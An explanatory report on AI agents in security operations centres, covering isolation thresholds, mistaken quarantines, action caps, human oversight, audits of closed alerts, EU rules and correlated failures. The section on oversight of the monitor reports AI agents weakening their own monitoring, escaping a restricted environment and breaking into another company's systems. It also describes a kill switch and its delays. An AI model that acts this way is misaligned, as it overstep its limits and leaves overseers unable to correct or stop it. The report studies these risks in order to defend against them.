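Suppose acting at once avoids a loss of $50,000. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500, the threshold is 500 ÷ 50,500, or about 1%. If wrongly isolating a hospital server costs $500,000, the threshold is 500,000 ÷ 550,000, or about 91%. The same evidence can therefore justify isolating the laptop at once while leaving the decision about the server to a person. For Frick's unused addresses, *C* is close to zero, so the threshold is too.

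*L* has to be a net figure, because isolating a server interrupts its service even when the attack is real. If the interruption costs $500,000 whether or not there is an attack, an *L* of $50,000 means the attack would have caused $550,000 of damage during the wait. If the attack would have caused less than $500,000, *L* is negative, and the system should leave the server connected even if the attack is certainly real. A hospital would also have to put a price on harm to patients, which is a strong reason to leave such a decision to people.

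*L* shrinks when people respond faster. If an analyst can approve an isolation within two minutes, acting at once might save only $2,000. The laptop's threshold then rises to 20% and the server's to 99.6%. An organisation could reasonably let its system isolate laptops on weak evidence at night and require stronger evidence during the day.

In the example network, about 0.2% of raw alerts are real attacks, which is below the 1% needed to justify isolating even a laptop. If every alert concerned a laptop and the system isolated each one, it would avoid about $990,000 in losses a day but cause about $5 million in disruption. If an agent with AIDA's benchmark error rates triaged the alerts first, about 14% of the remaining cases would be real. Isolating those laptops would avoid about $970,000 in losses a day, and the mistaken isolations would cost about $58,500. If the same cases concerned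 hospital servers, the mistakes would cost $58.5 million. Good triage can thus make automatic isolation worthwhile on laptops without making it safe on critical servers.

Microsoft says it keeps the detectors behind Defender's containment actions at 99% precision or more, measured on production data, which is a much higher bar than 1%. If the laptop figures above are realistic, this is far too cautious for a single laptop. At a *p* of 50%, isolation would still be worth $24,750 on average (half of $50,000 minus half of $500).

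A vendor has reasons to be stricter, since one bad detector can trigger wrong actions at thousands of customers at once. The 99% figure is an average, so individual cases may be much less certain. According to trackr.live, real-world false positives also depend on the activity in each customer's network, which Microsoft cannot control.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on estimates that few organisations can make precisely. If wrongly isolating the laptop really costs $5,000, the threshold is 9%. Booker and Musman, of the non-profit research organisation MITRE, admit they chose the costs in their model somewhat arbitrarily.

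Their model also shows the limits of treating a response as a single choice between acting and waiting. The network has four machines, two of which are targets. The defender gains 10 points for each step without a compromised target, loses 800 if the attacker takes one, and loses 30 for resetting one of the machines that lead to them. Since a reset loses 30 points whether or not the attacker is there, it would be worthwhile as a one-off decision once the chance of preventing an imminent compromise passed 30 ÷ 800, or 3.75%. But the defender can also wait a step for another sensor reading. With unreliable sensors, the best strategy becomes so complicated that some versions of this four-machine problem needed a decision graph with more than 100,000 nodes.

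The rule's most serious fault is that it evaluates each action separately, while a central error repeats the action everywhere. Suppose a new detector flags a file that is on all 20,000 devices in the example network, and the system estimates a 50% chance that the file is malicious. Each device is far above the 1% threshold, so the system isolates all of them.

If the file is harmless, isolating 20,000 devices at $500 each would cost $10 million. The real cost would be higher, because the $500 figure applies only when colleagues can cover for the person whose laptop is offline. The avoided loss doesn't multiply by 20,000, because all the alerts concern the same suspected attack. Suppose stopping the whole organisation would cost $40 million, and isolating every device would save $5 million if the attack is real. The threshold for isolating them all is then 40 ÷ 45, or 89%. A 50% suspicion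 would justify isolating any one device, but not all of them.

A sudden flood of alerts should also change *p*. The example network has about 20 malicious events a day, so alerts on every device within an hour may well mean the detector is wrong. A fast-spreading worm could produce the same pattern, so a person should check the alerts.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. CSO Online describes a test by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, who built a network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder working through several of them. Defender responded by disabling all 18, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could use the domain. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, Enriquez (2026) presents this as a way for attackers to make a company's defences lock it out.

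Defender correctly detected the simulated intruder's activity, but it disabled the accounts without accounting for the combined effect, so a very high *p* gave no protection. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper but told CSO Online that customers should keep automatic disruption on, since opting out raises their risk, and exclude particular users or devices where necessary. One test on an 18-account network can't show how often the attack would work against a large company with such exclusions in place.

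### Three mistaken quarantines in 2026

Three incidents in the first half of 2026 show how a central mistake spreads. In each, the security software kept running but acted on a wrong verdict, unlike in the outages where the security system itself failed.

The first began on 2 February, when an outside company's file reputation data marked a harmless file as malicious. SentinelOne, which sells EDR software, uses that data to judge which files are trustworthy. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) lists seven affected regional services in the United States, Canada, Germany, Australia and India. SentinelOne corrected its own copy of the data and instructed all its customers' devices to allow the file. It declared the incident resolved three hours and 50 minutes after its first public notice.

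The error's consequences depended on each customer's settings. Any affected customer could receive false alerts, which wasted analysts' time, but devices lost their network connection only at customers that had turned on automatic enforcement.

In the second incident, Microsoft Defender removed part of the system that Windows uses to decide what to trust. A root certificate is a file that lets a computer verify the identity of websites and software makers. Attackers had breached DigiCert, a company that issues certificates, and used certificates they obtained to sign malware. Microsoft tried to have Defender detect the malicious certificates, but the detection logic was too broad and matched DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026).

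PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that the false alarms began around 3 May and involved two root certificates present on nearly all Windows systems. Tech Newsday traces the problem to an update released on 30 April. Defender deleted the certificates from some of the machines that raised the alert, though no published count shows how many. Some users reinstalled their operating systems because they thought an attacker had got in.

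Microsoft corrected the detection within days. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically. This worked for most machines, but Notebookcheck reports that administrators who restricted updates had to check by hand, and that some users still saw the alert on a later version. Some users had already spent time reinstalling Windows before the fix.

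The third incident was the hardest to undo. Kaseya sells Datto RMM, which IT staff use to monitor and repair computers remotely through an agent (an ordinary background program, not an AI). On 20 May, an update to Defender's definitions caused Defender to quarantine a new version of this agent as malware. Kaseya's *Datto RMM* (2026) lists six affected regional platforms in Europe, the United States and Asia-Pacific, but not the number of devices that went offline.

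Microsoft released corrected definitions within about six and a half hours of Kaseya's first notice. These stopped new quarantines but did not reverse the old ones, because Microsoft offered no automated way to restore the file. IT staff had to repair each affected device by hand, and they had lost the tool they normally used for remote repairs. IsDown's *Datto RMM* (2026), an outage-tracking service's copy of Kaseya's notices, shows that Kaseya closed the case on 2 June, after it finished releasing the new version.

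The same thing happened on 29 June with the next version of the agent, and devices again needed manual repair. In its review, Kaseya promised more testing against security products before each release. At the end of July, some antivirus software flagged another version, and according to IsDown, the incident lasted about 86 hours.

In the published accounts, none of the three main errors came from an AI model's judgement. SentinelOne's software looked up a file in a faulty list, and Microsoft's software applied faulty detection definitions. The cause is slightly less certain for Kaseya's agent, because Kaseya was still waiting for Microsoft's full explanation of the June repeat when it published its review. Ordinary rules also carried out the quarantines after each detection.

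AI can make the same kind of mistake. In late July, SentinelOne's Static AI engine, a machine-learning model that classifies files, flagged legitimate parts of Apple's macOS as malware after an operating system update. N-able's *Known Issue* (2026) lists the login window and the App Store among the flagged parts and reports that affected Macs became unstable. SonicWall's *Capture Client* (2026) says SentinelOne would exclude the known files centrally and then release a corrected version of its software, and that customers could change a setting in the meantime.

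These incidents weaken the premise that mistakes are easy to undo, even for actions that most organisations consider safe. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had used antivirus software's removal of malware as an example of a low-regret action. That is usually true of quarantining one file on one computer, but quarantining the same essential file on thousands of computers is closer to disconnecting a site.

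### Caps and automatic expiry

A cap limits how many actions a system may take in a given time before it has to stop and ask a person. Suppose the cap in the example network is 20 automatic isolations an hour. An agent with AIDA's error rates would pass on about 137 cases a day, or six an hour on average, so the cap would rarely interfere with normal work. If a faulty detector flagged all 20,000 devices, the system would isolate 20, at a cost of about $10,000, before stopping to ask.

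The system must stop completely when it reaches the cap. If it only slowed to 20 an hour, it would isolate 160 devices during an eight-hour night. The part that counts actions should be separate from the model that chooses them, so that a faulty model can't raise its own limit.

Caps work better when they also count actions with the same cause. A limit on how many devices may quarantine the same file would have suited the DigiCert and Kaseya errors, in which each computer took only one or two actions. The count has to cover the whole network, because the activity on any single computer would not have looked unusual.

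Different actions need different caps. The example network might let the system disable at most five accounts an hour and take no automatic action against administrator accounts. In Enriquez's test, such limits would have left at least 13 accounts working, including the one needed to restore the others. An intruder who steals an exempt account would also be protected from automatic action, so alerts about those accounts should go straight to a person.

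A cap limits the response to a large, fast attack. If ransomware is spreading to 100 machines an hour, the system will isolate 20 and then wait. An intruder who knows about the cap could also set off 20 alerts on unimportant machines before attacking the real target. The organisation therefore needs someone on call who can raise the limit quickly, which brings back some of the human delay that automation was meant to remove. The cap is probably still worth having in the example network, because it applies only once a mistake would cost much more than $500.

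Automatic expiry limits how long a mistake lasts. The system isolates a device for a fixed time, then reconnects it unless someone extends the isolation. Defender's isolation is time-limited in this way, and Microsoft says the playbook at QNET included an automatic release to prevent prolonged disruption.

Expiry lowers *C* in the decision rule. Suppose the $500,000 for the hospital server comes from a ten-hour interruption at $50,000 an hour. If the isolation ends after one hour, *C* falls to $50,000, and with *L* still at $50,000 the threshold drops from 91% to 50%. But *L* will fall too if nobody investigates within the hour, because an intruder whose program is still on the server can resume when the connection returns. The system should therefore alert a person when it acts and again before the isolation ends.

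The timer should run on the isolated device. According to trackr.live, a laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN can't reach Defender's cloud service once Defender has isolated it, so a release command from the console might never arrive. Defender also keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a device that is switched off, so an isolation order should expire too. Otherwise, a laptop could lose its connection on Monday over an alert that an analyst dismissed on Friday.

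Setting an action to expire helps only if the software can reverse the action by itself. A deleted file, for example, stays deleted after the timer runs out. Defender had only quarantined Kaseya's agent, so the agent could have been restored, but Defender had no way to do this automatically.

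## What human oversight requires

With AIDA's error rates, the example network's triage agent passes about 137 cases a day to analysts and closes about 9,900 alerts without anyone seeing them. A person could oversee the agent by approving each action before it happens, by watching the agent and interrupting it, or by reviewing its decisions afterwards. Each method helps only if the overseer can change the outcome, which takes enough time, good evidence, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to correct it.

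### Approval before each action

At 03:14, the agent asks the analyst on duty to approve disabling the payroll clerk's account. The agent waits for an answer, so the analyst has the authority to change the outcome. It is harder to give the analyst enough time and evidence to judge the request.

If each of the 137 daily cases leads to one request and the analyst spends two minutes on it, approvals take less than five hours a day. Investigating every case properly, at 30 minutes each, takes 68 hours. Two minutes is enough to read the agent's summary but not to search the logs again, so a quick approval depends on the evidence the agent collected. In one ALERT-BENCH case, AIDA's challenger and judge accepted a wrong dismissal because the investigator had found too few records. A person reading the same summary would have lacked the missing records too.

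The agent also doesn't need approval for its most common decision, closing an alert, because closing one changes nothing on the network. Approval can stop the agent from locking out a clerk who is on holiday, but not from closing the alert when a thief has the clerk's password. Having people approve every closure, at two minutes each, would take 330 hours a day.

### Supervision with the power to interrupt

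Under this arrangement, the agent acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. A single action usually happens too fast for the person to stop. In the QNET case, the workstation was offline 26 seconds after Defender's AI models selected it for isolation. A supervisor couldn't have read the case in that time, but could have stopped a mistaken series of isolations after the first few.

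The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, possibly after hours of watching the agent act correctly. People are poor at this, so the program that enforces the agent's action caps should also sound an alarm when the agent takes an unusual number of actions. The supervisor then needs a list of what the agent has done and the records behind each action.

The authority to stop the agent matters most at night. If a junior analyst has to phone a manager first, the agent keeps working during the call. The organisation also has to decide in advance what stopping means, since machines the agent has already isolated stay offline until someone or something reconnects them.

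### Review afterwards

A reviewer can spend half an hour on a case and search the original logs, if those logs still exist. But the review may come too late to prevent harm. Reopening the clerk's alert after three days might still prevent a theft, but it can't recover data that has already left the network.

Review mostly improves later decisions. If a reviewer finds that the agent keeps searching the wrong hours, they can correct its instructions, provided they have the authority to change them. If an outside supplier runs the agent, the client may have to ask the supplier to make the change.

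*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that supervising regulated firms after the fact becomes ineffective when they use autonomous AI. Regulation usually assumes that the people responsible for an activity can foresee and control its risks. An agent that chooses its own methods weakens both assumptions. The paper also warns that a language model's explanation of its reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. Although the paper covers online platforms, data protection and finance, this warning applies directly to a SOC. A reviewer should therefore check which searches the agent ran and what they returned, and give less weight to the agent's written reasons.

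### From false alarms to missed attacks

Many SOC staff expect oversight to weaken as they get used to AI. Thurner and colleagues' 25 interviewees named 15 ways a SOC could use language models, including writing reports and detection rules, triaging alerts, analyzing malware and training new staff. At one company with more than 150,000 employees, a language model already helped triage alerts about logins from two distant places, similar to the alerts in Layman and Roden's experiment.

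Earlier studies of SOCs found that staff worried mainly about false positives, but these interviewees worried more about attacks that a model would dismiss and nobody would recheck. One security chief described the change as going from "chasing ghosts to missed attacks", which gave the paper its title.

Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. The researchers had included it in a list of five risks for interviewees to rate, and they acknowledge that discussing the list may have made those risks seem more important. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output, which is stronger evidence of over-reliance than the ratings because people have a reason to hide it.

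One SOC manager said that when a tool works well, someone might skip a review because it's easier, then skip another, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. Interviewees also blamed inexperience, time pressure, fatigue and persuasive wrong answers for lapses in checking. Some thought analysts would feel less responsible for a decision they shared with a machine.

The interviewees' proposed remedies also have problems. Most wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. If the example network's agent wrongly escalated 5% of harmless alerts instead of 1.2%, analysts would receive about 380 more cases a day, and the extra time pressure would encourage them to trust the agent. Many interviewees wanted models to show their reasoning and sources, but one engineer pointed out that a model can give a convincing argument for a wrong answer.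 Some also thought that only experts can spot a model's errors, although juniors may use it most.

Few organisations had the safeguards that their staff recommended. Almost all the interviewees mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents or past incidents before it answers, but only one used it. Interviews can show what practitioners fear and what they say they do, but not how often over-reliance causes a missed attack.

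### Experiments on automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored simulated flight instruments, and some of the students had an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

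Reed and colleagues cite a more recent experiment, *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI even when the advice conflicted with other information they had. Neither experiment used security analysts.

The best security evidence, Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing agent, is more reassuring. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to rubber-stamp its malicious verdicts. But each analyst handled only 25 emails, too few to show the slow loss of caution that the SOC manager described. The rubber-stamping result also concerns malicious verdicts, where over-reliance causes false positives. Missed attacks come from relying on harmless verdicts, as analysts do when they skip emails the agent has marked harmless.

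Thurner and colleagues propose a better test, in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The researchers would vary the model's reasoning, sources and stated confidence to see which of these make analysts accept wrong answers.

Evidence on loss of skill comes mainly from other fields. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall.

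In a SOC, using an agent could strengthen some of the analysts' skills and weaken others. Working by hand, the example network's ten analysts investigate 160 alerts a day and see a real attack about once every three days. With the agent, about 19 real attacks a day reach them. They would get far more practice with real attacks but less at picking one out from many harmless alerts, which is the skill they need to catch the agent's mistakes. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees compared this to losing the ability to read a paper map. Analysts could keep in practice by regularly investigating some closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdict, which would also serve as an audit.

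### Auditing the closed alerts

An agent with AIDA's miss rate of 3.1% would miss about 0.62 of each day's 20 attacks, leaving them among the 9,900 alerts it closes. Reviewers who checked a random 1% of those alerts, or 99 a day, would find one missed attack about every 160 days on average. The agent would miss about 100 attacks in that time.

Even this review takes more time than the example network's team has. At 30 minutes each, 99 alerts take about 50 hours a day, and the team has only 12 of its 80 hours left after investigating the agent's escalations. In 12 hours it can review 24 alerts, and at that rate it would find one missed attack in about 660 days. It would take longer if reviewers fail to recognise some of the attacks they look at.

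Finding no missed attacks is also weak evidence that the agent works well. If the agent misses *m* attacks a day, a 1% review should find 1.6 × *m* of them in 160 days, and the chance of finding none is e^(−1.6*m*). That chance is still about 5% when *m* is 1.9. Reviewers could therefore find nothing in 160 days even if the agent misses three times as many attacks as AIDA's benchmark results suggest.

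Random review is much better at finding careless investigations than at finding missed attacks. Suppose the agent closes 2% of alerts based on a search that failed or covered the wrong account. A daily sample of 99 closed alerts would contain about two of these, and a reviewer can recognise them without knowing whether there was an attack. So reviewers should judge how well the agent investigated each alert as well as whether its verdict was right.

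**Targeted review** concentrates on the closures most likely to be wrong. In the dataset described earlier, the ranking method that Uetz and colleagues tested put 43 of 44 attack alerts in the top tenth. If it worked as well on closed alerts, reviewers who checked 99 from the top tenth each day would find a missed attack about every 16 days. It would probably do worse, because attacks that the agent wrongly closed are likely to rank low too.

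Targeting also depends on knowing how the agent fails. A filter for closures with no records behind them would have flagged about a third of the simpler ALERT-BENCH designs' misses, but none of AIDA's seven, which all had records behind them.

**A second detector** rechecks the closed alerts and sends disagreements to a person. If both detectors have AIDA's error rates and make mistakes independently, the second would flag about 117 of the closed alerts a day, including 0.6 real attacks, and cost about $1,100 to run. Reviewing 24 of the flagged alerts a day would reveal a missed attack about every eight days. If both detectors use the same model or search the same incomplete logs, they may miss the same attacks. Using a different kind of evidence is safer. For example, the organisation could create a decoy account that no employee has reason to use, so that any login to it is suspicious.

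**Planted test attacks** are the most direct way to measure the miss rate, and they could also be used to compare analysts with agents. If the organisation planted ten a day, an agent with AIDA's miss rate would miss one about every three days. After 100 days and 1,000 tests, the organisation could estimate the miss rate to within about one percentage point. The tests need varied attacks and ordinary-looking accounts, or the agent may do well only on the tests, and even a good set covers only attacks that somebody thought to plant. They also need safe targets, because an agent that can act alone may isolate the machines involved.

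| Method | Average wait with 99 reviews a day | With 24 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | 160 days | 660 days |
| Targeted review, using a ranking | 16 days | 68 days |
| Disagreements with a second agent | 2 days | 8 days |
| Ten planted attacks a day | 3 days | 3 days |

The first three rows give the wait for a real missed attack. The last row gives the wait for a failed test, which doesn't depend on the number of reviews. The figures for ranking and the second agent are optimistic, for the reasons above.

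With 12 analyst hours a day, the example network could reasonably combine these methods. Analysts would need about five hours to investigate the planted attacks that the agent escalates, which would also test the analysts. They could spend most of the remaining seven hours on cases where the two agents disagree, and the rest checking a few randomly chosen alerts that the agent closed for unexpected mistakes. None of these methods would find attacks that never raised an alert.

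### Oversight of the monitor itself

Audits depend on reliable records. If the agent can edit detection rules, delete logs or choose which closures a reviewer sees, it can weaken the checks on its own work, whether by mistake or otherwise. This has happened outside SOCs. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened parts of the system that monitors them for misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

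A SOC can reduce this risk by keeping the agent's permissions separate from the monitor's. The agent would write to a log that it can't edit, and a separate program would draw the audit sample. Changes to the monitor would need approval from a person who can see exactly what will change.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, intended to prevent or limit harm if one of them fails. The company can also stop its research jobs through a central system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that when a job requests output, the software running the AI model checks the job's identity number with Control Room. Once a person or system orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests. The job may still receive output for up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily.

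OpenAI put this check in the software that runs the models because the code of individual research jobs varies and changes often. A SOC could likewise put its halt outside the agent, but the halt would have to stop more than the model. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the rest of a halted job may keep running without the model. A playbook the agent had already started might similarly keep isolating machines, so the halt should also suspend the agent's playbooks and its access to accounts and devices.

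Control Room denies all requests if it fails. This is sensible for research, which can wait. In a security operations center, the same design would let an intruder switch off the defensive agent by attacking the halt service, so people would need to be ready to take over.

The 35 seconds are also a small part of the full response time, because they start only when the stop order arrives. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September case in which a model reached the live internet during training. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If every step took that long, the stop order would come after 48 minutes. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't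 published how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

The monitor itself needs testing. OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying recorded activity from a July incident in which its agents escaped a restricted environment and later broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, according to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had expanded the system after that incident. A SOC could replay past intrusions in the same way, and occasionally disconnect part of the monitor to check that somebody notices.

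OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. At the same proportion, monitoring the example network's agent would add about $220 a day to its running cost of $1,100 a day. Analysts' time would probably cost the SOC far more.

### What laws and official guidance require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output and override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

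These rules cover evidence, skill and authority better than time. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks and autonomy, but it sets no minimum for review time or for the share of decisions to check. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. Warning analysts about over-reliance will help little if they have only two minutes per case.

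The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment. The rules for AI in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by October 2026 only one had been published. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that systems in service before these dates are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly.

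Most tools used only for cybersecurity will probably stay outside the high-risk class. Annex III covers AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supply, but Recital 55 says that components used "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an example of a tool outside the high-risk class. It monitors an electricity grid's communication networks, alerts security staff to possible intrusions and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that could isolate a grid control computer would be different, because a mistake could affect the power supply. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, controlling another system that performs a safety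 function can make a system high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines don't clearly settle how this applies to an agent bought only for cybersecurity.

Recital 55 is also not a general exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) separately exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity from remote biometric identification. But Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) reports that the draft guidance for AI in regulated products lists cybersecurity systems as potentially within scope.

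Employment law also matters because a SOC monitors staff. Faegre Drinker explains that an AI system listed in Annex III can't use the exemption for lower-risk systems if it profiles people, and that this is particularly relevant to monitoring tools that score behaviour. A score that helps the SOC detect a thief using a clerk's account looks like cybersecurity, but the system could become high-risk if the employer used the same score to judge the clerk's reliability.

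In the United States, the main general guidance is voluntary and comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) asks organisations to define and document human oversight, and to assign responsibility for overriding or switching off a system that doesn't perform as intended. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its *Cyber AI Profile*, which covers both the use of AI for cyber defence and the security of AI systems.

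An organisation could follow exactly the May 2026 advice from CISA and its partner agencies on approving high-impact actions and still never check the 9,900 alerts its agent closes each day.

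## Single points of failure and shared blind spots

If one AI agent triages all of the example network's alerts (about 10,020 a day), one fault can affect every office at once. The problem may be a single point of failure, a cascade or a correlated failure, and each needs a different remedy.

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. If the example network has one login service and it breaks, nobody can log in. Adding a spare usually solves this problem.

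In a cascade, one failure causes the next. If the login service fails, the triage agent can't reach the logs, so alerts pile up, and the backlog may overload the agent once logins work again. The damage is smaller if each part can keep working for a while without the others.

In a correlated failure, several components fail in the same situation because they share a cause. Two login servers that install the same faulty update will both crash, although neither crash causes the other. A spare server protects against this kind of failure only if it doesn't have the fault that made the original fail.

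### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a correlated failure

On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's EDR software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. The machines crashed because each ran the same program and received the same faulty file, not because the failure spread from one machine to another.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule whose definition listed 21 input values, when the code of the program on each device, called a sensor, supplied only 20. The sensor receives new detection rules in small files, so CrowdStrike can respond to new attacks without releasing new software. The company introduced this rule type in February 2024 for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data.

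The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule of this type accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value there. CrowdStrike's validation program passed the rule because the program was also written for 21 inputs. The sensor then tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too.

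CrowdStrike had tested the rule type with 12 automated cases, all of which accepted any value in the 21st field. It had not run the new rule itself in the sensor's rule-reading code, and it sent the rule to customers without trying it on a small group first.

The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. But the sensor loads early in Windows startup, so many affected machines crashed again before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair these by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

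### Cloudflare, November 2025: a single point of failure

Cloudflare carries web traffic for its customers and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person. On 18 November 2025, a faulty input file for this one model stopped most of the traffic on Cloudflare's network.

According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC. A query that listed the features the model uses to score requests then began returning duplicates. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that carried the traffic had a limit of 200. The duplicates pushed the list over that limit, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

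The diagnosis took hours, partly because the fault came and went. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database produced bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, which seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, coincidentally went down at the same time. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

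Customers on an older version of the software saw no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away ordinary visitors. A SOC's agent could also fail without showing an error. If a broken agent's verdict defaulted to "harmless", it would close all 10,020 alerts a day, and the analysts would see only an unusually short queue.

### Amazon, October 2025: a cascade

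The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how two automated processes deleted the database's network addresses in Northern Virginia.

Programs look up these addresses in DNS, the internet's address book. One process draws up lists of addresses, and AWS runs three copies of a second process to publish them, so that publishing can continue if one copy fails. That night, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it published the list, another copy had published a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer list with its old one. The faster copy then deleted old lists, including the one now in use, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The automation couldn't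 repair the empty record, so engineers had to do it by hand.

The failure then spread through other services (times are Pacific):

1. From 23:48, programs could not find DynamoDB. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers needed it for regular checks, so it gradually lost its hold on those servers and could not start new virtual machines on them.
2. Engineers restored the addresses by 02:25. The management system then tried to re-register so many servers that its attempts timed out before they finished, which created still more work. Engineers limited new requests and restarted parts of the system, and it recovered by 05:28.
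3. New virtual machines then had to wait for their network settings because of another backlog.
4. Automatic health checks failed on machines that were still waiting. The failover system, which is meant to route traffic around faults, took working capacity out of service until engineers switched it off at 09:36.
5. The last services named in the overall timeline recovered at 14:20, nearly 12 hours after the original fault had been over.

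A SOC could face a similar backlog. If the example network's triage agents stopped for 14.5 hours, about 6,050 alerts would pile up. At four minutes an alert, 28 agents running around the clock can handle 10,080 alerts a day, only 60 more than arrive, so the backlog would take about 100 days to clear. With 56 agents it would take about 14 hours.

### None of the three was an AI misjudgement

No AI model made a wrong judgement in any of these outages, so they cannot be used to estimate how often AI is wrong. CrowdStrike states that the faulty rules were separate from its AI detection. Cloudflare's model received a bad file, and Amazon's address processes were ordinary programs.

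The CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Amazon outages show how central automation fails, and an AI-run SOC would depend on the same kind of automation. CrowdStrike's validation program relied on the same wrong number as the rule it was checking. At Cloudflare, a fault in a model's data feed stopped services that didn't need the model's output. At Amazon, spare copies meant to keep the service running helped cause the outage.

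AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the system kept responding but returned wrong results, so the site locked out legitimate customers. An AI monitor that misses attacks also keeps running, so a spare that waits for it to stop will never take over. Two monitors could instead run all the time, but this helps only if they miss different attacks.

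### How many attacks two monitors both miss

Suppose two monitors check every event in the example network, either one can raise an alert, and each misses 3% of attacks. For each attack, let *X* be 1 if the first monitor misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *Y* the same way for the second. The product *XY* is 1 only when both miss, so its average over all attacks is the share that get past both.

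The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two vary together. The averages are both *p* = 0.03. A variable that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance is that variance multiplied by the correlation *ρ*. So:

share missed by both = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

At a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.0009 + 0.3 × 0.0291 = 0.0096, or about 1%. The example network has 20 attacks a day, or 7,300 a year.

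| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Attacks missed a year | Chance that the second monitor misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.09% | 7 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 0.38% | 28 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 0.96% | 70 | 32% |
| 1 (identical blind spots) | 3% | 219 | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.3 between the two monitors, more than ten times as many attacks get past both as would if the monitors were independent. The second monitor is still useful, since one monitor alone would miss 219 attacks.

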